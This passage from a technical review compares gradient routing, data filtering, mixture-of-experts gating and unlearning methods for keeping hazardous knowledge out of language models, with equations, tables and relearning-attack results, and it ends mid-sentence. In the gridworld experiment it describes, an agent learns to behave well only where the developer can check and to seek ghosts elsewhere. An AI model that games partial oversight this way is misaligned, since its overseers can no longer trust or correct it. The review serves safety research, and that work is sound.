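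In the other situation, where labels were missing, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues removed the labels from half of the data for models with 400 million parameters, and trained the core and every module together on unlabelled batches. With all modules off, the ratio on forgotten topics was 0.60, against 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA, which treated unlabelled data as general text. The ratio on general text was 0.96, slightly below filtering's 0.99. To get this result they had to shrink each module from 10% of the ordinary MLP's width to 1.25%, so the method needs some tuning when labels are missing. In an online discussion of the work, they caution that these are two isolated experiments and leave open how much their method differs from LoRA.

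Roland and colleagues also trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, with the forget topics fixed at 1% of the general text. At every size, the modules and LoRA stayed close to a model trained only on general text and virology. For all three methods, the compute ratio on the forgotten topics fell as the models grew. The researchers think small models learn mostly general language from any text, while large ones learn more field-specific knowledge that no other text can supply.

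The ratio behind this trend compares each model with an ordinary one of the same size, but Roland and colleagues point out that in absolute terms the larger models are still better at the forgotten topics. The trend in relearning comes partly from the test itself, because half a million tokens is about a fifth of the virology data for the smallest model but only 0.2% for the largest. The two largest sizes also had only one run each. The 5-billion-parameter run did better on virology than intended because it mixed topics within each update but kept the oversampling meant for unmixed updates.

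### Opening part of a hard partition

A developer can also soften a partition by leaving some parameters out of it. Shilov and colleagues tried this with Selective Gradient Masking because their default version produced a poor model for trusted users. Before ablation, that model had a compute penalty of 85% on biology, because labelled biology articles had updated only the small removable part.

In the loosest variant, training on labelled biology articles also updates the embeddings and the second matrix of every MLP, and the removable part has 256 hidden units per layer. The penalty on biology before ablation falls to 30%. The model is then 3% worse than an ordinary one on medicine, chemistry and earth science, and 1% better on general text. After ablation, the penalty on biology is 88%, compared with 99% for the default version and 95% for a model that never trained on the labelled biology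 articles.

When these percentages are near 100%, small gaps between them represent large differences. An ordinary model would need 12% of its computation to match the ablated loose variant on biology, 5% to match the filtered model and only 1% to match the default version. By this measure, the loose variant keeps more than twice as much biology as the filtered model. A developer who needs only the restricted model would do better to filter. The loose variant makes sense when one training run has to produce both a restricted and an unrestricted model.

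This partition is still hard, because labelled biology data updates each parameter either fully or not at all. It is softer only in how much of the network the rule covers. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the open parameters, because the loose variant also has four times as many removable units as the default and uses more labelled general text.

### Separation without a list of forbidden topics

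All these methods need someone to label the forget data before training. *Learn to be Unlearned* (2026) avoids this with clustered gradient routing. An algorithm sorts the training data into groups by meaning. The developer divides the model's parameters into separate blocks, and a small trained router picks the block that gets the main update for each group. The forward pass still uses all the parameters. To remove an example later, the developer freezes the router and applies an existing unlearning method to the block that holds the example.

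On two standard unlearning benchmarks, TOFU and MUSE, this method left the model more useful after unlearning than the competing methods did, with comparable forgetting and privacy risk. It therefore reduced damage to other knowledge, but not leakage. This is plausible for a soft partition, because each group mainly updates its own block but some of the information will still be in other blocks.

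The natively unlearnable models of Ghosal and colleagues, which give each source its own small set of sink neurons, are at the soft end of the range. Their shared neurons learn from every document, much as the shared parameters do when p_as is 1. Roland and colleagues call this the main difference from their own method, which keeps some of the forget data from the shared parameters in the hope of better isolation. Nobody has compared the two methods directly. The shallow separation at p_as = 1 on the children's stories would count against the natively unlearnable design, but that design's removal of the Harry Potter books withstood a relearning attack. One possible reason is that the shared neurons tend to lose the details of a single source but retain a broad topic because it keeps recurring.

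### The price of a little sharing

On the children's stories, raising p_as from 0 to 0.3 increases the compute ratio by 0.04 on general stories and 0.07 on retained topics. On forgotten topics, it increases the ratio by 0.08, both before and after fine-tuning. A little sharing therefore improves the model but does not separate retained from forgotten topics more cleanly. The gap between them stays at about 0.19 up to p_as = 0.3 and shrinks to 0.15 at p_as = 1.

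Roland and colleagues recommend a p_as of 0.3 to 0.5, which makes sense if the developer wants one modular model to replace several filtered ones. If the forgotten knowledge is dangerous enough to justify a weaker model, 0 is the better choice by their own figures. However, they ran the sweep only on stories, where most of what the topics share is everyday English. Virology papers share ordinary biology with the hazardous material, so each increase in p_as might let in more of the knowledge the developer wants to keep out.

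## Absorption of unlabelled data by removable parameters

The sharing probability p_as applies only to batches with a forget label. When a classifier misses a virology paper, the network trains on it along with the general text, and the paper's gradient can reach every kept parameter. In several experiments, routing still fails much less than filtering on such data, and Cloud and colleagues proposed absorption as the reason.

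They argue that routing labelled data into the removable region builds features there, such as neurons that respond to text about viruses, that are useful for more text than the labelled examples. The removable region also takes part in the forward pass on an unlabelled virology paper, so its features reduce the model's error on that paper. Since a network learns from its errors, the kept parameters then learn less from the paper and do not form the same features. Cloud and colleagues add that the process may reinforce itself, because the unlabelled paper also trains the features that help to predict it.

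An experiment on a model with 303 million parameters gives direct evidence that routing a few words can build a broader feature. Wherever the next token was "California", the gradient could reach only one number of the model's main vector in layers 6 to 18. After training, the vocabulary was ranked by how closely each token's output weights aligned with that number. "California" came first, "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" were in the top ten, and "Yosemite" and "Schwarzenegger" were in the top 300, although none of these other tokens had been routed. The list also contains some tokens with no obvious connection to California, such as "timeout".

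### Why a smaller error means less learning

Let p be the probability the model gives to the correct next token, so that the loss is −log p (the cross-entropy). Suppose only two words are possible, and the model gives the correct one a score of z and the other a score of 0. Then

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))  and  gradient of the loss with respect to z = p − 1.

Backpropagation multiplies every earlier gradient by p − 1, so all of them shrink as the prediction improves.

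Now let z = a + b, where a comes from the kept parameters and b from the removable ones. If both start at 0, p is 0.5 and the gradient on each from an unlabelled example is −0.5. If labelled data have already raised b to 3 and a is still 0, p is 0.95 and the gradient is −0.047, less than a tenth as large.

The gradient for b shrinks equally, so each unlabelled example still changes a and b by the same amount. The kept score is lower only because b also learns from the labelled examples. The table shows the result of plain gradient descent on 1,000 forget examples, half of them labelled, with a learning rate of 0.1. Before training, p is 0.5.

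| Training | Kept score a | p after ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering out the labelled half | 3.85 | 0.98 |
| Routing, with b switched off on unlabelled examples | 3.85 | 0.98 |
| Routing, labelled and unlabelled examples mixed | 1.66 | 0.84 |
| Routing, all labelled examples first | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Routing, all labelled examples first, then b frozen | 0.72 | 0.67 |

With mixed data, absorption more than halves how much the kept score grows, but it is far from complete. It works better when fewer labels are missing. If a tenth of the examples are unlabelled, the kept score ends at 0.42 with routing and 2.18 with filtering. The order of the data also matters, because b protects a only once b has grown. This suggests placing labelled forget data early in training, although a real network might forget some of what it learned from them before the unlabelled data arrive.

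Adam can weaken this protection because it rescales gradients. This affects kept parameters that learn only from forget data, such as the embedding of a rare virus's name. Kept parameters that also learn from general text retain most of the protection.

In a real network, the removable part can also learn more from unlabelled data because its units are more active. The gradient of a weight leaving a hidden unit is the error multiplied by the unit's activation. If a removable unit has an activation of 2 on virology text and a kept unit has 0.2, an unlabelled virology paper changes the removable unit's outgoing weight ten times as much. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* reserves the word "absorption" for this unequal share and calls the effect of the smaller error "inoculation". Cloud and colleagues also use "absorption", but their argument relies mainly on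 the smaller error, so the word means partly different things in the two papers.

### Keeping the forward pass open

In hard separation (the second row of the table), a developer can block only the gradient, or can also switch off the removable part in the forward pass. If the removable part is off on an unlabelled example, it can't reduce the error there, so the kept part learns as much as it would under filtering.

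Cloud and colleagues' version of DEMix replaces each MLP with two experts, one for labelled forget data and one for everything else. Only one expert runs on any given text, which blocks both the forward and backward passes through the other. A feature in the forget expert therefore doesn't stop the other expert from learning the same feature.

Roland and colleagues' experiment with half the labels missing fits this prediction. Their modules, which also ran on unlabelled batches, removed far more than filtering did. The LoRA adapters, which are absent while the base model trains, did no better than filtering.

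Under Selective Gradient Masking, the removable parameters absorb nothing from a hazardous paper that the classifier confidently labels as harmless, because they are switched off on labelled retain data. In their main test of missing labels, Shilov and colleagues put every missed Spanish story in the unlabelled group, which is the favourable case because the removable parameters can still absorb from it. A developer who uses this method should give the retain label only to text that is almost certainly clean.

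The open forward pass also lets gradients from unlabelled text flow back through the removable units into earlier kept layers, which can learn to supply those units with useful input. A commenter on the forum post *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* expected knowledge to leak into earlier layers this way and suggested a stop-gradient behind the removable weights. Selective Gradient Masking protects the earlier layers on labelled forget data, but not on unlabelled data.

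The post warns that the removable region must be large enough to hold the unwanted knowledge. But Roland and colleagues had to make their modules smaller when labels were missing, so a larger region is not always safer.

### Forest stories with missing labels

Cloud and colleagues also tested Expand, Route, Ablate with missing labels, on the same stories about trees and forests. They removed the labels from some of the forget stories, and every method then treated those as retain stories. For each setting, they trained at least five models on 400,000 stories each.

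The competing methods were filtering, DEMix with its forget expert deleted, and 500 steps of RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a model's representations of forget data. Each method was judged by how much it raised the loss on forget stories and how much of that rise remained after retraining on 64 forget stories.

Expand, Route, Ablate did best on both measures whenever labels were missing. The ordinary model's forget loss was 1.47. According to approximate figures in *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering*, Expand, Route, Ablate raised forget loss by 0.5 with half the forget stories labelled, and filtering raised it by 0.3. With a quarter labelled, the increases were about 0.25 and 0.15 respectively.

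With DEMix, deleting the forget expert made the model better at predicting forget stories unless every forget story was labelled. The remaining expert had trained on far more text, including the unlabelled forget stories, so it predicted forget stories better than the forget expert did.

With complete labels, the advantage of routing disappeared. RMU gave the highest forget loss at first, but retraining undid most of it, and filtering was the most robust. After correcting for general damage, Expand, Route, Ablate was about as robust as RMU. Applying RMU after Expand, Route, Ablate gave more robust removal than either method alone.

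Routing also made the model worse on retain stories, in proportion to the amount of data routed, so some of the rise in forget loss may come from general damage to the model. A commenter on the forum post argued that this drop in performance would determine whether leading AI companies adopt routing. Absorption could make the drop larger, because ablation also deletes any useful knowledge that the removable region has absorbed from unlabelled text.

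The negative mask weights could also explain the advantage over filtering. If half the forget stories have labels, an unlabelled story pushes the original neurons towards "tree" with a strength of 1, and a labelled one pushes them away with a strength of 0.75. These pushes largely cancel even if the added neurons absorb nothing, whereas filtering has no opposing push. The experiment therefore shows that the full method tolerates missing labels better than filtering, but not how much of this comes from absorption.

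Shilov and colleagues' Spanish experiment is cleaner because its masks are all 0 or 1. Under filtering, the loss on Spanish fell quickly once the filter missed even a few stories. With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, the routed model ended with almost the same Spanish loss as a model trained with a perfect filter. It also learned less English, about as much as the model trained with the 99% filter had after 80% of its training. But at any given English loss, the routed model had a higher Spanish loss than the 99% filter model, so slower learning does not explain the difference. The low leakage ratios also suggest strong absorption.

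Spanish is probably an easy case, though, because most of its words never occur in English stories, so features for Spanish have little other use. Virology, by contrast, shares much of its vocabulary with the rest of biology.

### When labels cover only a few words

In their virology experiment with the 0.7-billion-parameter model, Cloud and colleagues tested absorption by routing only 20 kinds of token, so the labels covered only part of the topic. After repair and retraining, the loss was still 0.182 above its original level on virology text, compared with 0.032 on web text.

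The loss on virology text still rose by 0.171 when the 20 routed tokens were left out of the calculation. If the method had only made those tokens less likely, leaving them out should have removed most of the increase. The removable neurons had evidently become useful for predicting other words in virology text. This supports the claim that routed features serve a broader topic, but it is weaker evidence that the kept parameters learned less, because deleting neurons that the rest of the network relies on would also raise the loss on unrouted words. At this size, Cloud and colleagues report neither a filtered model nor a control with the same neurons deleted but no routing.

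### Corrupted photographs

A related effect occurs in image classifiers when the removable part is added only after training. In *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025) corrupted 1,000 training images and identified 10% to 100% of them to the method. They gave the images random wrong labels in one version, swapped labels between two classes in another, and in a third added a small visual trigger to the images and labelled them all as the same class.

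One method adds new neurons to the trained network and makes the original part unlearn the known corrupted images. It then trains the network on all the data again while the original part continues to unlearn those images. All the known corrupted images share one path through the new neurons, and every other image gets its own random path. The shared path is intended to also absorb the corrupted images that nobody identified. After training, the method discards the new neurons.

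Averaged over the three kinds of corruption and all the discovery rates, the repaired network labelled 81% of the corrupted images correctly, compared with 54% for a network retrained from scratch without the known corrupted images. Both were right on about 90% of clean test images. In a run where the trigger and half the corrupted images were known, the original part of the network at first gave the wrong label associated with the trigger 99% of the time. This rate fell to about 10%, the level of chance, while the corruption remained available through the added neurons.

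Retraining does badly here because the network can learn the trigger, a pattern that all the corrupted images share, from a few missed images. A random wrong label does little harm beyond its own image. Hazardous facts repeated across many documents are more like the trigger than like random wrong labels, so a filter that misses a few of those documents may be much less effective than its accuracy suggests.

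But most of the improvement over retraining comes from parts of the method other than redirection. Schoepf and colleagues multiply accuracy on corrupted images by accuracy on clean ones to get a combined score, which was 73.4 for the full method, 69.8 without redirection, and 48.5 for retraining. The other parts include actively unlearning the known images, which ordinary gradient routing does not do.

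### What the gradients show

Shilov and colleagues looked for absorption in the gradients. They gave a model trained with every Spanish story labelled new stories in both languages, with no masks. For each story, they measured the size of the gradient on the kept and removable parameters, divided by the size of those parameters.

Spanish stories produced larger relative gradients in the removable parameters than in the kept parameters, and much larger ones than English stories produced in the removable parameters. English stories mainly updated the kept parameters. Shilov and colleagues take this as confirmation of absorption.

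The evidence is weaker for the kept parameters, which matter most for leakage. Their gradients from Spanish were only slightly smaller than those from English. The difference should be larger if absorption protects these parameters as well as the low leakage suggests. Shilov and colleagues suspect the direction of the gradients matters as well as their size. For example, large gradients would mostly cancel if they pointed in different directions from story to story.

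The measurement also comes from a model trained with complete labels, so it shows how gradients behave once the separation exists, but not whether the separation forms when labels are missing. A more direct test would switch off the removable parameters and measure how much the gradient from Spanish text on the kept parameters increases. If the argument about smaller errors is right, the increase should be large.

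The pattern may not be general either. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* reports that in exploratory runs on toy tasks, gradient sizes did not differ strongly between the kept and removable neurons. The paper calls its evidence for absorption weak, although its method also suppressed reward exploits that the monitor had missed.

Another of its experiments suggests that smaller errors are not the whole explanation. In supervised fine-tuning of a 32-billion-parameter model, the comparison method trained the removable neurons on labelled examples, froze them, and then trained the kept neurons on the rest. Routing, which trains both sets together, worked better. In the table's arithmetic, however, freezing b does better, with a kept score of 0.72 compared with 1.66 for mixed routing. An unequal share of the updates could explain the difference, but the experiment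 had only one run per method.

### Whether better filters would do as well

A good enough filter would make absorption unnecessary. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, show how much filters can improve. They tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology in models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They filter individual tokens instead of whole documents. One version leaves the medical tokens in the text but ignores the loss on them, which amounts to a mask weight of 0 for every parameter at those positions. The other ignores the loss and also replaces the tokens with a placeholder.

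At 1.8 billion parameters, an ordinary model needed about 1/7,000 of the computation to match the medical loss of the model trained with placeholders, and about 1/30 to match that of the model trained on filtered documents. Token filtering also did less damage to biology for the same effect on medicine. It therefore deals with unwanted passages in otherwise harmless documents.

Filtering depends on accurate labels. When Rathi and Radford flipped some of the classifier's labels at random, filtering became much less effective, and the first few errors mattered most. Even their best classifier disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens.

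They offer two remedies. The first is to lower the classifier's threshold so that it removes nearly all the medical text, along with much harmless text. With enough computation, a model can learn most of the harmless material from what remains, but in their experiments more aggressive filtering lowered performance in all areas. The second is to rely on classifiers becoming more accurate than the labels they were trained on. A token classifier with 224 million parameters became more accurate than the 13-million-parameter classifier that had supplied its training labels, but document classifiers did not improve this way.

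These results weaken the case for routing wherever good token labels are available. With complete labels, Roland and colleagues' modules only match filtering, and routing usually reduces general performance somewhat. Routing does better when labels are missing, but the experiments showing this compared it with filters that remove whole stories or documents. A fair test would give both methods the same imperfect token labels, discarding the marked tokens in one run and routing them in the other. Rathi and Radford mention gradient routing as a possible way to avoid filtering, and worry that very capable models could learn dangerous abilities from the few examples a filter misses.

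A developer who filters the data first and routes what is left can't get the full benefit of both methods. Training on labelled forget data builds the features that absorb the unlabelled data, so if a filter discards all the text it recognizes as hazardous, the removable parameters have no labelled examples from which to build those features.

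## Expert networks with hard and soft gates

Filtering and gradient masks both need labels before training, whereas in conditional computation a part of the network called the router chooses which experts to use. In a transformer, the experts are usually parallel MLPs, and the router scores each of them for every token. If the router learns to send virology text to experts reserved for it, most of the gradient from that text goes there too, even when nobody labelled the text. The gates determine how much of the gradient still reaches the other experts.

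### How a gate scales an expert's gradient

The layer's output is the gate-weighted sum from the introduction, y = G₁E₁(x) + … + GₙEₙ(x). With a softmax gate, the router gives expert i a score zᵢ, and Gᵢ is e^(zᵢ) divided by the sum of these exponentials over all experts. If δ is the gradient of the loss with respect to y, backpropagation gives

gradient of expert i's weights = Gᵢ × Jᵢᵀδ

gradient of the score zᵢ = Gᵢ × δ·(Eᵢ(x) − y)

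Here Jᵢ contains the derivatives of the expert's output with respect to its weights. The gate therefore acts like a mask weight on the expert, except that it also scales the expert's output. According to the second line, training raises an expert's score if moving the output towards that expert's answer would lower the loss. *Router Drift Control* (2026) derives the same expressions for a router that selects a few experts and makes their gates add up to one. When this router does not select an expert for a token, both of that expert's gradients are exactly zero on that token.

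Since a softmax gate never reaches zero, a kept expert always learns a little from forget data. If its gate is 0.01 on virology text and the model trains on 10,000 similar virology examples by plain gradient descent, with the error staying the same throughout, the expert would receive as much signal as from 100 examples with a gate of 1.

In practice, the error shrinks as the removable expert learns. Suppose each expert outputs a single number that starts at 0, the target is 1, the loss is half the squared error, and the learning rate is 0.1. The removable expert has a gate of 0.99 and the kept expert has a gate of 0.01, so the removable expert moves 99 times as far at every step. When the error reaches zero, the kept expert has moved only to about 0.01, and the remaining examples no longer change it.

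A top-k gate does better than a softmax gate as long as the router makes no mistakes. But a misrouted example trains the kept expert at full strength, and the removable expert is inactive, so it can't reduce the error. The table compares a softmax gate with a top-1 gate on the same 10,000 examples.

| Gate on the kept expert | Its output after training |
|---|---|
| 0.01 on every example | 0.01 |
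| 0 on every example | 0 |
| 0, except for 10 misrouted examples | 0.65 |
| 0, except for 100 misrouted examples | 1.00 |

Misrouting one example in a thousand is enough for the kept expert to learn most of what the examples teach. This comparison favours the soft gate because all the examples teach the same thing. If each contained a different fact, a hard gate that misrouted 100 examples would expose the kept expert to only 100 facts, while the soft gate would pass it a weak signal from all 10,000.

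The soft gate also depends on the removable expert being able to learn. If that expert stayed at 0, the kept expert would drift to 9.5 but contribute only 0.095 to the output. Deleting the removable expert would then expose the drift, because the remaining softmax gates would again add up to one, giving the kept expert full weight. Adam largely cancels even the factor of 0.01 for weights that learn only from forget data, as it does with fractional masks.

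Soft merging averages the experts' weights instead of their outputs. It has the same gradient property, since each expert's gradient is Gᵢ times the gradient of the averaged weights. None of these gates protects the layers that all inputs share, so attention and embeddings learn from every virology passage, whichever expert processes it.

### Training a router that makes hard choices

A hard choice is difficult to learn because it has no useful derivative. *ProbMoE* (Zhao, Shao et al., 2026) writes the output of a top-k layer as a sum over every possible set of k experts, where each set's term is multiplied by an indicator that is 1 if the set is selected and 0 otherwise. As the router's scores change, the indicators stay constant until one expert replaces another in the top k, and then they jump. Standard training ignores the indicators and differentiates only the gates of the selected experts.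 The router therefore learns how to weight the experts it chose, but not whether others would have done better.

If the softmax runs over all experts before the selection, an unselected expert's score receives a gradient, −Gᵢ × δ·y, but this gradient does not depend on what that expert would have produced. If the softmax runs only over the selected experts and only one is selected, its gate is always 1 and the router gets no gradient. *φ-Balancing for Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) therefore leaves out the softmax when only one expert is selected.

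Early routing choices can also reinforce themselves. *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* (2026) derives that the gradient of an expert's input weights and the gradient of its vector in the router are both multiples of the input. The weights and the vector therefore accumulate the same inputs, those that the router sends to that expert. This should help preserve a good separation once it exists, but it could equally entrench a bad one.

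*RouterInterp* (2026) notes that, without intervention, routers tend to send most tokens to a few experts and leave the rest undertrained. The usual remedy is a load-balancing loss, which encourages even use of the experts. This conflicts with reserving an expert for a rare topic. With 64 experts and one expert per token, even use would give each expert about 1.6% of the tokens. Virology made up about 0.25% of Roland and colleagues' text, so at least 84% of the tokens sent to an expert reserved for virology would come from unrelated text.

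Another common term, the router z-loss, keeps the scores from growing too large by penalizing the square of log(e^(z₁) + … + e^(zₙ)). Adding the same number to every score leaves the softmax gates unchanged, so without a penalty the scores can drift upwards. Large scores are a problem in low-precision arithmetic. In the 16-bit format bfloat16, representable numbers between 64 and 128 are 0.5 apart, so rounding one score can change the ratio between two gates by up to 28%. The z-loss addresses this instability but does not direct forget data to the right expert.

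Gradient estimators address the missing derivative. A straight-through estimator makes a hard choice in the forward pass and uses the derivative of a smooth function in the backward pass. If s is 1 for a selected expert and 0 otherwise, and m is the probability of selecting it, the program computes

stop_gradient(s − m) + m.

The value is s, but the gradient flows through m. *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (2026) describes how such an estimator sends gradients to every expert's routing weight. Another method, Gumbel-softmax, adds random noise to the scores and then applies a softmax with a low temperature. Zhao and colleagues note that Gumbel-softmax often has high variance or bias.

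The router can get a better signal without breaking the separation between experts, because an unselected expert's gate is still 0. But Zhao and colleagues compare their method with DenseMixer, which also computes and updates unselected experts during training, so a developer who wanted hard separation would need to add a gradient mask. The method Zhao and colleagues propose selects experts at random, according to probabilities that the router learns. This exposes the router to alternatives, but it must occasionally send forget data to a kept expert.

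The benefit of a better estimator varies with the model. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned two mixture-of-experts models on school mathematics problems. On OLMoE, which has seven billion parameters, their method scored 50.2%, compared with 45.9% for conventional routing and 44.9% with the router frozen. On a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, all three scored between 53.2% and 53.4%. Another estimator, SparseMixer, reduced the Qwen model's score from 38.7% before fine-tuning to 1.3%. Its designers meant it for pretraining, so the test may be unfair, but the result shows that changing how a router is trained can greatly reduce accuracy. Freezing the router on Qwen made little difference, which suggests that developers can sometimes avoid this problem by not training the router during fine-tuning. Roland and colleagues avoid it altogether by using labels to switch their modules.

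### A gate and a mask in a gridworld

Cloud and colleagues tested gates and gradient masks, separately and together, in a small reinforcement-learning experiment. An agent moves around a five-by-five grid containing a diamond and a ghost. The developer wants it to reach only the diamond, but can see which of the two it reached in only some episodes. The agent can tell which squares the developer can check, so it can learn to behave well only there.

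The agent's network has a diamond expert and a ghost expert. A sigmoid gate Γ, between 0 and 1, mixes them as

Γ × diamond expert + (1 − Γ) × ghost expert.

Reaching either square earns a reward of 1. When the developer sees that the agent reached a diamond, stop-gradients let only the diamond expert learn from the reward within this mixture, and an extra loss pushes Γ towards 1. In ghost episodes, only the ghost expert learns from the reward, and the extra loss pushes Γ towards 0. Unlabelled episodes train both experts and the gate normally. After training, the developer sets Γ to 1, which switches off the ghost expert.

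Routing made the experts specialize early in training when the gate was fixed at 0.5, but on average the effect faded. The experts did not specialize reliably with a learned gate and no routing. The agent's performance was stable when a learned gate was combined with routing. Cloud and colleagues suggest that routing reduces the noise from a gate that is still poor early in training.

The gradient formula also suggests why routing needs the gate later on. With Γ fixed at 0.5, an unlabelled episode weights both experts' gradients equally, which works against their specialization. If a learned gate sets Γ to 0.9, the diamond expert's gradient gets nine times the weight of the ghost expert's, so the separation extends to episodes without labels.

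When the developer could check 5% of the squares, the combined method did about as well as the alternatives did with six times as much oversight. One alternative gave the agent a reward of −1 for every ghost the developer saw, and the agent learned to avoid ghosts under oversight and to seek nearby ones elsewhere. Another trained only on episodes whose outcome the developer understood, and it failed to learn the best behaviour when oversight was below 40%.

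The separation was still incomplete. The agent almost never went out of its way to reach a ghost, but it would walk onto one that lay on the shortest path to a diamond. Its final score was about 0.2 below that of a comparison agent whose developer could see every outcome. The network was also an easy case for separation, since both experts read the grid directly and shared only one final layer, whereas a language model has far more shared parameters.

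### Reserved experts in a pretrained model

*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* combines masks and learned routing in language models with tens of billions of parameters. Its method, REX, starts from a model that has already learned hazardous knowledge and is meant to move that knowledge into new experts. In each layer, the researchers count how often the router uses each expert on hazardous text and on general text. They copy the eight experts whose use on hazardous text most exceeds their use on general text, and these copies become the removable experts. They also scale down the originals, because unchanged originals would compete with the copies for the same tokens, and setting the originals to zero would badly damage the model.

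Under the masks described in the introduction, the new experts are the only experts that learn from hazardous text. General text updates only the old experts, and attention, embeddings and the other shared layers stay frozen. The router learns from both kinds of text, guided by two soft penalties. The first applies when the new experts' share of the gate weight falls below a minimum on hazardous text or exceeds a maximum on general text. The second pushes their scores on general text at least a set margin below the selection cut-off, because an expert with even a tiny share still takes part once selected. The penalties are necessary because the finished model must route text without labels.

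On biosecurity text, the new experts' share of the gate weight rose from 17–27% to 65–76%. Roughly a quarter to a third of the weight still goes to experts that stay in the public model. These experts get no gradient from labelled hazardous text, but they contain what they learned before the masks were in place.

The main test is WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology on which guessing scores 25%. On one of the three models, Intern-S2, deleting the new experts lowered accuracy from 79.4% to 64.3%. Deleting the same number of randomly chosen old experts lowered it only to 78.9%, so the larger drop was specific to the new experts. But most of the hazardous knowledge remained in the old experts and the shared layers. When the researchers then applied the unlearning method RMU to the remaining MLPs, accuracy fell to 29.6%, a drop more than twice as large as the one from deleting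 the new experts.

The benefit of the reserved experts is clearer after further training. The researchers trained each model without gradient masks on 250 million tokens of instructions, from which they had removed life-science material. They removed the REX models' removable experts only after this training. The table gives WMDP-Bio accuracy, with RMU alone for comparison.

| Model | Original | REX, before further training | REX, after | RMU, before | RMU, after |
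|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 83.2% | 32.4% | 42.8% | 44.1% | 78.3% |
| Intern-S2 | 83.4% | 29.6% | 55.0% | 37.4% | 82.0% |
| Gemma 4 | 78.9% | 33.6% | 41.3% | 29.2% | 60.8% |

The researchers attribute the difference to the router, which continues to send related tokens to the removable experts, so the updates are removed along with those experts. The 25-point rise on Intern-S2 shows that this protection is only partial. The test also represents the case where a developer trains the full model before releasing the reduced one. Someone who downloads the reduced model would fine-tune it without the removable experts, so those experts could not absorb the updates.

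REX also removes some general knowledge. Qwen3.5's accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell from 82.4% to 77.2% before the further training. Across the three models, ten biology and health subjects accounted for 57% to 75% of the drop in MMLU accuracy, although they make up 15% of its questions.

### A deliberately leaky partition

*Persistent Memory Through Triple-Loop Consolidation Under Stochastic Unit Turnover* (Lou, 2026) directly tests whether a small leak in a working hard partition is harmless, using a simulation outside ordinary neural network training. The simulated units form eight groups, and each input activates the group whose past inputs it most resembles. Units die when they run out of energy, and new units start from a stored average of what their group has learned.

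Lou then let the other groups receive a fraction of each input. The score measures how distinct the groups' contents remain, with 1 as the maximum.

| Fraction of the input that other groups receive | Separation score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.959 |
| 0.1 | 0.959 |
| 0.3 | 0.956 |
| 1 | 0.812 |

Leaks of up to 30% made almost no difference. Lou tested nothing between 30% and 100%, so the separation could start to fail anywhere in that range. Removing the mask also made units die 4.4 times as fast, so mixed inputs do not explain the whole drop.

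This is weak evidence about gradient leakage because the system uses no backpropagation and the leak is in the input. The score measures how distinct the groups are, and groups can remain distinct while each holds some of another's information. The stored averages also continually restore each group's content, which gradient routing does not do. The data are synthetic, with six runs per setting, and the simulator is proprietary. Lou has a commercial interest in the design as founder of a company that develops related technology and inventor on a pending patent.

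Roland and colleagues' sweep on children's stories is more relevant because it varied gradient sharing in language models. It showed no such safe range.

### Soft gates that stop learning

Soft gates have a derivative everywhere, but it can become too small to be useful. If a sigmoid gate has the value w, its derivative with respect to its score is w(1 − w). This is 0.25 when the gate is half open and 0.0099 when w is 0.01, so a nearly closed gate learns about 25 times more slowly for the same error signal. Closing a soft gate reduces leakage, but it also makes mistakes slower to correct, such as when the gate has wrongly closed on ordinary biology.

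Prenkaj, D'Angelo and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Routing for Unlearning*, designed a loss around this problem. They leave the language model frozen and add small networks to its last four blocks. These networks control the coordinates of the model's main vector that vary most between forget examples. For every token, they multiply each chosen coordinate by a gate between 0 and 1. Training minimizes

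mean gate on forget data + λ × (mean gate on retain data − 1)².

The forget term is linear because squaring it would weaken the gradient further as the gates close. At the measured values, squaring would have made the gradient roughly 8 to 50 times smaller. The retain term is squared so that its gradient disappears as the gates approach 1.

If the gating networks could not tell the two kinds of data apart, every gate would settle at 1 − 1/(2λ), which is 0.5 for the λ = 1 that Prenkaj and colleagues chose. On a standard test with fictional authors, the gates averaged 0.01 to 0.06 on forget data and 0.79 to 0.85 on retain data, so the networks had clearly learned the distinction. The gates on retain data stop short of 1 because the pressure to open them fades near 1, while the pressure to close gates on forget data remains and the same networks are subject to both. Prenkaj and colleagues accept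 this as an intended compromise. They based their argument for this loss on the gradients and did not train with the alternatives.

The method is also sensitive to how many coordinates it can gate. For Phi-3, gating only the top 1% of coordinates instead of the top 5% lowered a combined measure of usefulness from 0.38 to 0.08. Prenkaj and colleagues found that the remaining gates close more strongly to compensate, so gating fewer coordinates can do more damage.

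On a test about real people, adversarial prompts recovered little from the gated Phi-3 model. Its answers had a recall of 0.052, compared with 0.250 for the next-best method. The gates reduce leakage in the model's outputs, but every original weight is still there, and deleting the gates restores the original model exactly. This contradicts Prenkaj and colleagues' conclusion that the knowledge is gone. Gating may be sufficient for a company that runs the model on its own servers, but it offers no protection once the weights are public.

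### Using saturation to resist later training

In *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) deliberately saturate internal gates to try to make a released model hard to train on forbidden material. In many language models, each hidden unit of the MLP has a gate that applies the function SiLU(u) = u × sigmoid(u) to its input u. The derivative is 0.5 at u = 0, about −0.03 at u = −5 and almost zero at u = −10. If forbidden text drives u far below zero, little gradient reaches the weights that feed the gate.

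Before they built the defence, Li and colleagues tested how much masking such units could achieve. They briefly trained a copy of a two-billion-parameter model on one set of facts about fictional authors and recorded which units changed most. They then trained the original model on other facts about the same authors, with the gradients of those units scaled down. Scaling them down further generally prevented more learning, but even completely blocking the top 10% of units in every layer reduced the gain by only 24%. The program kept the total size of each update the same as in ordinary training, so larger changes to the remaining parameters could compensate for much of the masking.

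The defence itself uses a penalty instead of a mask, since an attacker who controls the training program can remove a mask. Li and colleagues again train a temporary copy on forbidden text and find the units whose input u rises. They discard the copy and train the original model with a penalty on those units,

penalty = max(0, u − τ)²,

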